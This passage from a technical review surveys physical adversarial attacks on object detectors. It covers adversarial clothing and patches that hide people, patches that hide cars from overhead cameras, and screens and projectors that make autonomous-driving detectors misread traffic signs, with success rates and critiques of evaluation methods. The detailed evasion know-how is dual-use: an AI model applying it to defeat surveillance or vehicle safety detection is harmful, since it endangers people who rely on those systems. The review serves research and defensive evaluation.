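In the same period, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, investigated whether patterns transfer between detectors. Their loss covers every candidate box, not just the highest-scoring one:

L = E[ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

Sᵢ is a raw score that is positive when the detector detects a person. A candidate box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The loss penalizes scores between −1 and 0 because a small change in the picture could make those boxes reappear.

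In digital tests, the patterns transferred well between detectors. A patch trained on YOLOv2 with COCO photos reduced that detector's average precision for people from 63.6 to 10.7, and a Faster R-CNN model's from 82.2 to 21.5. Covering part of the body accounts for some of this loss, since a plain grey patch reduced the two scores to 48.0 and 50.0.

Wu, Lim and colleagues took 630 photos at 15 locations to test printed posters, and 360 photos at 10 locations to test eight clothing designs. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photos but did not work well against other detectors. The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, so its effect depended on the specific pattern and not just on its colours.

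Wu, Lim and colleagues also dressed printed photos of people in small paper patches and photographed these "paper dolls". The patches had no cloth to wrinkle, yet they did only slightly better than the posters. They concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's pixelation, processing and compression.

Their results also conflict with those of Xu and colleagues on thin plate splines, which made the pattern worse when added to the training, even on flat posters. They suggest that such complicated distortions make the optimisation harder. Another possible reason is that they used random warps to imitate crumpled fabric, while Xu and colleagues used deformations measured on a real shirt. One study also tested on still photos and the other on walking people. Movement probably matters, since *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100 percent for people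 standing still in printed clothes, but only up to 77 percent for people who are moving.

### Clothes that work from every side

A print on the chest does nothing when the camera is behind the wearer. Repeating it across the whole garment helps only partly, because the camera often captures pieces of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, using the patch of Thys and colleagues. On INRIA photos, the original patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 1.00 to 0.352, while random sections of a tiled version reduced it only to 0.827.

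AdvTexture is a fabric pattern designed so that any sufficiently large piece should hide the wearer from a person detector. The researchers first trained a generator that applies the same operations at every position, so it can produce a texture of any size. They then optimised a small repeating unit of the generator's input, treating opposite edges as joined and taking random sections across the joins so that the seams between copies also worked. Random sections of the finished texture reduced the detector's average precision to 0.362, almost as low as the complete original patch did.

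For the physical test, a tailor sewed T-shirts, skirts and dresses from printed polyester. Three people wearing them turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Hu, Huang and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, the average was 89.3 percent for a dress, 77.1 percent for a T-shirt and 28.7 percent for a skirt, compared with 9.2 percent for a random pattern. The clothes worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side, where the camera captured less fabric. The T-shirt's rate fell from 79.1 percent at 1.6 metres to 25.7 percent at 7 metres.

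A garment made for Faster R-CNN fooled that detector in 93.0 percent of cases and YOLOv2 in 61.7 percent, but the garment made for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN. The researchers measured the 70.1 percent success rate against YOLOv3 after halving the size of the video frames. The people in the original frames were outside the size range that the pattern attacked best, and someone wearing the shirt could not resize the frames.

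AdvTexture is bright and conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage. It uses a few fixed colours, each with its own control points, and a pixel usually takes the colour of the nearest point. Training moves the points, which reshapes the blotches. In a survey, 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts from 1 to 7 for naturalness. AdvCaT scored 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary patterns.

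Training put the texture on 3D models of a person, a T-shirt and trousers, and randomly warped both the fabric and the body. Three actors then turned in front of a camera 3 metres away, again giving 192 frames per outfit. The outfit hid them from Faster R-CNN in 85.94 percent of frames, compared with 99.36 percent in digital tests. A version trained without the warping hid them in 19.27 percent, and random camouflage hid them in none. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that training has to simulate how cloth deforms, though the benefit depends on how realistic the simulation is.

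The same study exposed a weakness in how earlier work measured success. Many studies, including the one that introduced AdvTexture, counted a person as detected only if a box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose the detector draws a box around a person that is twice as wide and one and a half times as tall as the true box. The IoU is 1/3, so the attack counts as successful, although an operator would see a box around the person. The table shows digital success rates against Faster R-CNN under different overlap requirements.

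| Texture | IoU of at least 0.5 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| AdvCaT | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% | 95.18% |
| Random camouflage | 1.10% | 1.04% | 1.02% | 1.02% |

AdvTexture had mostly displaced or resized the boxes instead of removing them. Its printed version's 93.0 percent success rate against Faster R-CNN used the 0.5 overlap requirement, so it may also count displaced or resized boxes as successes. AdvCaT avoided this problem but did not always transfer well to other detectors. In digital tests, the version made for Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 92.22 percent against the closely related Mask R-CNN, but less than 30 percent against YOLOv3.

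### Staying hidden for a whole video

All these rates count frames, but a single detection may be enough to raise an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore trained a matching shirt, trousers and hat on complete walking sequences. They simulated the movement of the fabric and gave each frame t a weight of

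wₜ = exp(2Lₜ) / Σₖ exp(2Lₖ)

where Lₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame. A frame with a confidence of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of one with 0.1, so training concentrates on the moments when the wearer is most exposed.

The outfit was trained on YOLOv3 and tested in 2,160 simulated videos and 200 filmed clips. A test counted as a complete success only if the detector never found the person in the video.

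| Version | Frames hidden, digital | Frames hidden, physical | Whole videos hidden, digital | Whole videos hidden, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Without sequence training | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

The full outfit hid its wearer in 86.2 percent of filmed frames, yet the detector found the person at least once in about 60 percent of clips. Sequence training raised the share of hidden frames by 15 percentage points and the share of completely hidden clips more than ninefold. The hat's large effect suggests that the head, which most earlier clothing left uncovered, is an important cue for person detectors.

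The outfit transferred better than its predecessors. In the filmed clips it hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84.1 percent of frames, from YOLOX in 80.9 percent and from the transformer-based Deformable DETR in 62.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.1, a harder test for the attack than Xu and colleagues used.

They also retested the older textures, though only in simulation. AdvTexture hid the person in 80.7 percent of frames and AdvCaT in 40.8 percent, whereas AdvCaT had ranked higher in the overlap comparison. The retest used a different detector, YOLOv3, and a simulated camera looking down from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, while the AdvCaT actors had stood in front of a camera near eye level. Rankings of adversarial clothing therefore depend heavily on camera position. The new outfit had an advantage in this comparison because it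 was trained on the same range of camera angles.

### Patches and clothes from 2026

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, returned to a square patch in April 2026. Their method, TriPatch, minimises a weighted sum of three attack terms and a penalty for extreme or noisy colours:

- The detection term is the average score of the boxes labelled "person".
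- The box term measures how well those boxes overlap the real person, giving more weight to high-scoring boxes.
- The NMS term penalises overlaps between the highest-scoring boxes.

The last term reduces the overlaps between boxes. Yan and colleagues intend this to make non-maximum suppression (NMS) delete more boxes, which is doubtful because NMS deletes fewer boxes when they overlap less. NMS also always keeps the highest-scoring box in a group, so it cannot hide a person on its own. The term may help because it multiplies each overlap by the two boxes' scores, so lowering the scores also lowers the term. In Yan and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

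The patches work well in digital tests. The table shows the mAP on INRIA photos for patches trained on the same detector they attack, with the detector's output on clean photos set to 100.

| Detector | Patch of Thys and colleagues | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 7.42 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 6.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 28.40 |

Newer YOLO versions were harder to fool than YOLOv2 but still failed badly. Patches that Yan and colleagues trained on YOLOv8 or YOLOv9 transferred well to the other model on digital images, with an mAP of 12.41 in one direction and 25.68 in the other. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which score belongs to which direction.

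Garments from the same year also have stronger evidence from digital tests than from physical ones. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) builds camouflage from small learned tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2 percent across several detectors. It also tests real garments at various distances and angles, but the average does not include those tests. *VFACamou* (2026) has a clearer physical test, in which the researchers filmed printed textures outdoors and counted the frames without a detection. They trained the textures on Faster R-CNN and also ran YOLOv8 on the videos.

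*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) extends the attack to systems that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Groups of two to four volunteers wore the adversarial clothes, ordinary clothes, or clothes with a random pattern made of the same kinds of material, or held an earlier patch. These controls let researchers separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of the unusual fabric.

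The physical evidence for TriPatch is much more limited than the digital evidence. Yan and colleagues showed examples of volunteers in offices and corridors, then tested a printed 24-by-24-centimetre patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. They describe the success rates as high but give them only in a chart. The greatest distance was 1.5 metres, which they call typical of far-range surveillance. At that distance the patch looks as large as the 40-centimetre cardboard patch of 2019 would from 2.5 metres, and many surveillance cameras are much further from the people they film.

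## How much is lost between the image file and the camera

The patch that works best in an image file may not work best in front of a camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches meant to hide cars from overhead cameras. Strips around a car lowered the detector's confidence more than a roof patch did in digital tests, but the roof patch did better when the patches were printed and filmed from above.

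### A patch on the car or around it

The roof patch measured 119 by 84 centimetres. The alternative was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, around three sides of the car. Woo and Lee also tried strips on only the left and right, but did not print them. The target was YOLOv3, trained first on COCO and then on overhead pictures of cars. The optimisation lowered the highest object confidence in each picture, as in the cardboard attack of Thys and colleagues.

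In image files, the cars' object confidence fell by an average of 85.51 percent with the three strips, 72.59 percent with the roof patch and 67.43 percent with the two side strips.

The June 2026 paper takes its physical results from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du, Chen and colleagues had already noted the reversal. They photographed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, with a Canon EOS M50 and a 15–45 mm lens. For a car park they used a drone at a fixed height of 60 metres, with a DJI Zenmuse X7 and a 24 mm lens. They trained the patches on these pictures, printed them on coated paper and filmed cars with and without them at 25 frames per second. The videos contain 5,225 frames of the street and 2,126 of the car park, and show cars in sun and shade, some of them moving.

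The table shows how much of a car's normal object confidence remained under attack. The printed results are for cars parked in the sun on the side street.

| Patch | Image files, Woo and Lee | Image files, Du and colleagues | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 27.4% | 28.8% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| Strips around the car | 14.5% | 18.6% | 42.9% | 74.8% |

The roof patch lost almost none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost much of theirs. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector draws a box at 0.5 or above. Based on Du and colleagues' digital results, the roof patch would lower the score to 0.26 and the strips would lower it to 0.17, so both would hide the car. When printed, the roof patch would lower the score to 0.23 for the grey car and 0.26 for the white one. The printed strips would lower it only to 0.39 for the grey car and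 0.67 for the white one, so the detector would still draw a box around the white car.

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, such as the road texture and the contrast at the car's edges. The strips therefore have to be in the right place relative to the car, and a small placement error or a change of viewpoint disrupts the effect. A roof patch stays aligned because it moves with the car.

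The explanation is plausible, but only these two cars allow a direct comparison. The roof patch's effect also varied widely in the car park, where it left 20.8 percent of the detector's confidence for a blue car in the shade, 50.9 percent for the grey car in the sun and 74.6 percent for the white one. Nobody tested the strips there because the cars stood too close together.

There is no reversal if the digital effect is measured by mAP. In Woo and Lee's results, mAP was 56.22 on clean pictures, 7.46 with the strips and 5.98 with the roof patch, so the roof patch was already slightly stronger in image files.

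Their finding about weather has the same weakness. When training some patches, the software randomly added snow, rain, fog or autumn colours to each picture, made it brighter or darker, or left it unchanged. Patches trained without these effects cut object confidence more in all six comparisons, even on test pictures with simulated weather. On those pictures, the roof patch cut confidence by 64.09 percent when trained without weather and by 54.44 percent when trained with it. Woo and Lee suspect that the different kinds of weather pull the optimisation in different directions and partly cover the patch.

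Yet the weather-trained patches do better on mAP in all six comparisons, though by less than one point for the roof patch in simulated weather. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather, so their camera tests can't show whether training with weather helps.

### Why a reversed ranking matters

If every patch lost half its effect when printed and filmed, digital tests would overstate the danger but still identify the best patch. A researcher could print one patch, measure the loss and correct the figures for all the others. If the ranking changes between digital and physical tests, no such correction is possible, and digital tests can lead an attacker to print the wrong patch and a defender to prepare for the wrong attack.

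The problem also affects training, because each gradient step moves the patch toward whatever works better in the simulation. If the simulation leaves out something important, such as errors in placing the strips, further training can improve the digital score while making the printed patch worse. This happened on a smaller scale with the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues, whose more detailed pattern worked better in digital frames but worse in physical ones.

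### How many pixels a patch gets

Part of the loss is simple geometry. A camera with a horizontal field of view θ and a frame W pixels wide gives a patch of width s, at distance d, a width in pixels of

n = W · s / (2 · d · tan(θ/2))

At a distance of 10 metres, a camera with a 60° horizontal field of view covers a scene about 11.5 metres wide. If its frame is 1,920 pixels wide, that is about 166 pixels per metre, so a 40-centimetre patch is about 66 pixels wide. If the detection software then shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the patch is only about 22 pixels wide.

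| Distance | Patch width in the frame | Patch width after resizing | Part of the patch covered by one pixel after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 133 pixels | 44 pixels | 0.9 cm |
| 10 m | 66 pixels | 22 pixels | 1.8 cm |
| 20 m | 33 pixels | 11 pixels | 3.6 cm |
| 40 m | 17 pixels | 6 pixels | 7.2 cm |

If the patch file has 300 by 300 pixels, each pixel the detector receives is an average of about 180 file pixels at 10 metres and about 2,900 at 40 metres. Averaging also creates colours that are not in the file. Narrow red and green stripes, for example, blend into a dark yellow. If the wearer turns 45° away from the camera, the patch appears 30 percent narrower.

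The loss also depends on the lens and the detector's input resolution. A lens with a 30° field of view would give the patch about 2.2 times as many pixels, and a detector that works at 1,280 pixels would keep twice as many as one that works at 640. Distance also makes the person smaller in the image. Someone 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres is only about 24 pixels tall after resizing, and a detector may miss a figure that small even without a patch. A test at long range therefore needs a control without the adversarial pattern.

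A digital test can include this loss by shrinking the patch to its real size in the scene. Du and colleagues did this, so lost pixels alone probably do not explain why their strips worked less well outdoors. Shrinking may also be why Woo and Lee's strips needed smoothing even in image files. Without the total-variation penalty, weather-trained strips cut object confidence by only 33.18 percent. A penalty weight of 1 raised this to 80.79 percent, but a weight of 40 made the pattern almost uniform in colour and lowered the effect to 47.19 percent.

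### What differs between cameras

Two cameras can give a patch the same number of pixels and still record it differently. Most of the differences arise in the sensor and in the image signal processor, the part of the camera that turns raw measurements into a finished picture:

- Each point on a typical sensor lies behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points. Manufacturers use different filters and different methods of estimation, so fine coloured patterns come out differently.
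- Exposure determines how much light the sensor collects. If it doubles, raw values of 150 and 200 on a scale up to 255 both reach the maximum, and the difference between them disappears.
- White balance multiplies the colour channels to compensate for the colour of the light. Take a patch colour with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50. A camera that raises red by 20 percent and lowers blue by 20 percent records 240, 100 and 40. One that does the opposite records 160, 100 and 60.
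- Sharpening increases the contrast at edges and can add bright or dark outlines that the pattern did not have.
- Noise reduction smooths out small variations between neighbouring pixels. It cannot reliably tell sensor noise from the fine detail of a patch.
- Compression affects colour in particular. Many video formats store one colour value for each block of two by two pixels, so a patch 17 pixels wide has only about eight colour values across.

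In the white-balance example, the two red values differ by 80 levels, ten times the limit of 8 set for many faint perturbations. A single camera can also change its exposure and white balance during a recording, such as when a cloud passes. People without a patch remain easy to detect under all these settings because detectors learn from pictures taken with many cameras. A patch lacks this robustness unless its maker includes these changes in its training.

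### Patches trained for unknown cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (NeurIPS 2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues presented a patch designed to work on cameras the attacker has never used. Image-processing software usually contains steps that have no useful gradient, so they first trained a neural network to imitate it, using 2,270 examples from an open-source camera simulator. The network takes a picture and six settings that control colour, tone and noise reduction, and outputs the processed picture.

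The training is a contest between the patch P and the settings Θ:

maximise over P, minimise over Θ: L( g(x, f(P; Θ)), y )

Here f is the image-processing network, x is a photo of people, g is the detector's output once the processed patch is in the photo, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss. The training alternates between two stages:

1. Keep the camera settings fixed and change the patch so that the detector makes more errors.
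2. Keep the patch fixed and change the camera settings so that the detector makes fewer errors.

The patch therefore has to work under the settings that weaken it most. Choosing the settings at random would instead be a form of expectation over transformation (EOT).

For the physical test, Wei and colleagues photographed a person holding each patch next to another person without one. They took 20 photos of each patch with each of two conventional cameras and four phones. The table gives the percentage of photos in which YOLOv5 did not detect the person with the patch.

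| Patch | Sony α7R4 | Canon DS126231 | iPhone 15 | Redmi K20 | Huawei P50 | Samsung S22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA, a patch attack from 2023 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New patch, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| New patch, random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
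| New patch, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The full method worked on every device. Training with random camera settings did not improve the average success rate, so the benefit came from training against the most harmful settings. But the camera model explains only part of the advantage over the patch of Thys and colleagues, because even without a camera model the new patch had an average success rate of 70 percent, about 52 points higher than theirs.

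T-SEA had a success rate of 44.5 percent on digital photos, compared with 19.7 percent for the patch of Thys and colleagues, but it almost never worked in front of a camera. Wei and colleagues attribute this to T-SEA often making the detector draw several boxes on the same person. In the physical test, they counted an attack as a failure if any box remained, even one that covered only half the body.

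The new patch did better in the physical test than in the digital one, where its success rate was 54.4 percent. However, the digital test covered 855 people in 288 varied photos and used a confidence threshold of only 0.001, whereas the physical test used posed photos and apparently a threshold of about 0.25. Comparing digital and physical success rates shows how much of the patch's effect is lost between the image file and the camera only if the scenes and scoring rules match, so these results don't show that a camera strengthens the patch.

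Wei and colleagues also argue that image processing tends to weaken patches, but their digital results do not clearly support this. Under four sets of simulated camera settings, the success rate of Thys and colleagues' patch rose from 19.7 percent to between 22.9 and 38.3 percent. Compression did not consistently weaken patches in real photos either. When Wei and colleagues saved the photos as JPEG files before detection, the success rate of their full method fell slightly, from 95.8 to 93.3 percent, but that of the version without a camera model rose from 70.0 to 90.8 percent.

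Small differences between devices mean little in this test, because one photo accounts for five percentage points. The attackers trained the patches on the same YOLOv5 model they were attacking, so they knew the detector, though not the camera. None of the devices was a surveillance camera or a car camera, which often have wide lenses and compress video heavily. The simulation also leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity, and it processes the patch but not the person around it. Retraining the detector on these patches reduced their physical success rate to zero.

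### Three ways to measure robustness

Physical tests are slow, and no two outdoor recordings have exactly the same light and angle. Researchers have so far tried to make the tests repeatable by running them in a laboratory with real equipment, in a simulator, or in a digital copy of a real place. Each method covers a different part of the capture chain.

| Part of the capture chain | Cut-outs and a screen | PADetBench | AdvScene |
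|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and material | Left out, the pattern is on a screen | Left out | Printed patches in seven scenes, left out elsewhere |
| Light and weather | Constant laboratory light | Ten simulated conditions | As in the original recording |
| Distance and angle | 2 to 9 metres, up to 45° sideways and 20° up or down | Five distances, eight directions, two heights | 2,457 rendered views per scene |
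| Lens, sensor and image processing | Real camera | Simulated camera | Real camera in seven scenes, rendered images elsewhere |
| Movement and folding cloth | Left out | Left out | Left out |

In November 2025, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* introduced a laboratory test with life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities. A screen in front of each figure shows one patch after another. The figure's pose, the light, and the patch's position and size stay the same, so differences in the detector's score come from the pattern. A black screen and a patch of random noise serve as controls.

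The researchers used the test for a patch designed to survive shrinking. During training, their software repeatedly groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small areas of a single colour. The optimisation can change both the colours and the boundaries of these areas. In digital tests on YOLOv2, with average precision on clean photos set to 100, the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 24.97, and two versions of the new patch reduced it to 22.23 and 16.28.

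The version that was stronger against YOLOv2 was weaker against six of the seven other detectors. For example, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 71.11 against that version and 68.86 against the other. Rankings from digital tests can therefore change with the detector, even before a camera is involved.

In front of the camera, both new patches usually lowered the detector's confidence more than the older one did, and all the patches tended to weaken with distance. But the results fluctuated, and the researchers could not fully explain sudden jumps at some distances. The old and new patches often failed when the people holding them moved, turned or stretched out their arms. The researchers also physically tested the patches on detectors they had not used in training, but considered the results too poor to report.

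Showing patterns on a screen is a fair way to compare them, but a screen emits light, whereas paper and cloth reflect it, and a screen can show colours that a printer cannot. The pattern that works best on a screen therefore might not work best on a shirt.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video-game engine, instead of in a laboratory. It applied patterns from 23 published attacks to virtual cars, people and signs, and ran 48 detectors on the resulting pictures. In the main test, each attack appeared in 7,200 pictures that covered every combination of weather, direction, distance and place. These conditions were the same for all attacks, so the comparison is much fairer than one between separate papers.

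The success rate here is the relative fall in recall. If a detector normally finds 90 percent of the cars but finds 45 percent with the pattern, the success rate is 50 percent. The patterns reduced detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent for vehicles but by less than 20 percent for people. The best vehicle attacks had success rates above 70 percent against some detectors, while most attacks on person detection stayed below 20 percent. AdvTexture, the repeating fabric pattern, was the most effective attack on person detection. Recent YOLO versions were among the hardest detectors to fool.

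These rates are much lower than those in many of the original papers. Lian and colleagues say this is because they used newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances from a test with YOLOv7, the attacks became noticeably more effective. They attribute the difference between vehicles and people to pattern design, since many vehicle attacks account for the car's three-dimensional shape, while most person attacks are flat patches. Size probably matters too, because vehicle patterns often cover the whole body of the car.

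The low rates do not measure the loss caused by a camera, because the benchmark involves no printer, fabric or real sensor, and most of the detectors were not the ones the attackers had designed their patterns for. The benchmark also includes some vehicle patterns made for other purposes, such as misleading software that estimates distances. Lian and colleagues illustrate the simulator's realism with a quiz in which readers try to pick out the simulated pictures from a set that is entirely simulated. But a picture that looks real to a person may not affect a detector the way a photograph would.

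*AdvScene*, from May 2026, starts with photographs of a real object taken from many positions. It uses Gaussian splatting to turn them into a three-dimensional model made of small, partly transparent coloured blobs. It then attaches a patch to the object's surface in the model and renders the scene from new viewpoints. This combines the real background of a photograph with the adjustable camera of a simulator.

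The researchers checked the method against real photos, which neither of the other two studies did for its simulated part. They printed patches, fixed them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photos per scene. For each photo, they rendered the same view in AdvScene. They also made a simpler version by warping the flat patch and pasting it into the picture, as most digital tests do. The table shows how often the patch produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

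| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photos | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
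| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |

The pasted patch worked in about 60 percent of pictures taken close up and at a steep angle, while the real one almost never worked. Over all eight rows, the pasted patch's success rate differs from the real patch's by an average of 19 percentage points, and AdvScene's differs by about 6.

The paper puts AdvScene's agreement with real photos at 99.30 percent because the overall success rates, 45.96 and 45.26 percent, differed by only 0.70 points. This overstates the agreement, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, where most surveillance cameras and road signs are, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 points and was less accurate than the pasted patch. The comparison also used an image classifier, so it does not show how accurately AdvScene predicts whether a patch will hide an object from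 a detector.

The larger experiment did include detectors, but only in rendered scenes. The researchers tested YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 with traffic signs recorded by cars. They subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, since an awkward view alone can make a detector miss an object. Patches generally worked best near the view they were optimised for and weakened as the camera moved away from that view. In the traffic scenes, moving the camera to one side often weakened the attack more than moving it to the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

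AdvScene also compared training methods. In attacks on classifiers, patches trained without EOT hardly worked beyond the original view. Training with changes in position, size and perspective helped the most, while training only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had almost no effect. The non-printability score also made little difference. But the rendered scenes do not simulate printing or the differences between real cameras, so they can show that geometry matters, but not that an attacker can ignore printing or image processing.

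## Screens and projectors that change the pattern during the attack

Unlike a printed pattern, one shown on a screen or projector can change during the attack, for instance when the camera moves from behind a car to its side. In principle, an attacker could compute a new pattern for every frame, as in the live attacks on video streams, but would have to do so fast enough and ensure that each pattern still works when filmed by a camera. The best-known demonstrations avoid the speed problem by computing patterns in advance and only choosing which one to show during the attack.

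### Screens on a parked car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues tried to hide a car from YOLOv2, with access to the model's weights. They fixed one flat screen to the back of the car and another to its left side, then moved a phone camera around the car from 4 metres away. The car stood in an underground car park, where the light was similar to that of a cloudy day.

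To make the patterns, they filmed the car with the screens attached, cut the video into 471 frames and marked the corners of each screen by hand. Marking the corners let their software paste a pattern exactly onto each screen and optimise it under random changes in brightness, contrast and noise. They divided the frames by viewing angle, optimised separate patterns for each group, and kept dividing until the success rate stopped rising.

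During the attack, a small computer displayed the stored patterns, and the researchers switched between them by hand as the camera moved. They computed no gradients at that stage. Their setup did not include a sensor to locate the camera, which a real attacker would need.

The table gives the success rates for a 45-degree range behind the car with both screens on. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 did not report a car at a confidence threshold of 0.5, even if it reported a truck instead. The columns differ in which detector output the training lowered.

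| Patterns shown in turn | Object confidence times probability of "car" | Probability of "car" alone | Object confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 68% | 81% | 40% |
| 3 | 64% | 35% | 29% |
| 4 | 52% | 17% | 25% |

Switching between two patterns raised the best result from 74 to 81 percent, but further switching lowered it, perhaps because each pattern then had fewer training frames. On the left side, the best result with two patterns was 12 percent, while a single unchanging pattern succeeded in 90 percent of frames. The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract therefore comes from a test without switching.

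Adding a second screen helped much more than switching patterns did. With one fixed pattern per screen, adding the side screen raised the success rate from 43 to 74 percent. Combining the best patterns for the back and the side gave 80 percent over a quarter circle. Patterns trained to avoid the labels "bus" and "truck" as well as "car" reached 72 percent on the same route, where an attack failed if the detector gave any of the three labels.

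Hoory and colleagues report no results for blank screens, so it is unclear how much the screens themselves contributed to the attack. The screens probably contributed little on the left side, because patterns trained only to lower object confidence never hid the car there.

Sunlight reflecting off the screens also weakened the attack, reducing the best success rate over the quarter circle from 80 to 23.2 percent at noon on a sunny day. The patterns worked in 71 percent of frames on a Fiat that resembled the original Hyundai, and in 51 percent on a Toyota of a different colour. They succeeded in at most 13.8 percent of frames against YOLOv3 and did not transfer to Mask R-CNN.

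### A moving screen beside the sign

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the screen was on a moving vehicle and the target was a traffic sign some distance away. Two small robot cars approached an indoor intersection. One carried a seven-inch screen on its side, and the other used a camera and a YOLOv5s detector to read the signs. The attack was meant to make the second car read an ordinary sign as a stop sign, so it would wait and let the first car pass.

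A car may check the detector's boxes against lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A false stop sign in an empty spot would fail that check. Chahe and colleagues therefore trained the patterns to maximise the product of the probability of "stop sign", the confidence that the box contains an object, and the overlap between the false box and the real sign's box.

They grouped their recordings into three clusters by the distances from the camera car to the screen and the sign, and trained one pattern for each cluster. During the attack, the car with the screen located the camera car with lidar and showed the matching pattern. It had no access to the camera car's images and computed no gradients.

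The table shows how often the detector identified the real sign as a stop sign with a confidence above 0.5. Chahe and colleagues evaluated about 1,000 frames for each type of sign.

| Real sign | Three patterns on the screen | One pattern on the screen | Printed pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

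Switching raised the success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, a more consistent gain than in the test with the parked car. Most frames still showed the correct sign or at least no convincing stop sign. The percentages are shares of frames and don't measure how often the second car stopped. The distances appear only in scatter plots, without a success rate for each range.

The difference between screen and print is much larger. Chahe and colleagues attribute it to the printer's limited colours, though a bright screen in an indoor room may also have had other advantages. Even on the screen, the patterns worked only because the training included a small neural network that imitated how the camera recorded the screen's colours. Without it, patterns that worked in simulation never worked in front of the camera.

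### Projected patterns and daylight

A projector can change an object's appearance without a screen attached to it. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto a real stop sign to hide it from detectors. The attacker can turn the projection on for one car and off for the next, which is not possible with a sticker.

A projector can only add light, so it cannot turn a red sign black or blue. To find which colours were possible, the researchers projected 27 colours onto the sign, filmed the results and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the sign's own colour and the projected one. They then optimised a 25 by 25 grid of coloured cells through this network, using Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to cover different angles, sizes and brightness levels. For YOLOv3, this took less than ten minutes. They finished the optimisation before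 the attack, and the projected pattern stayed the same while the camera moved.

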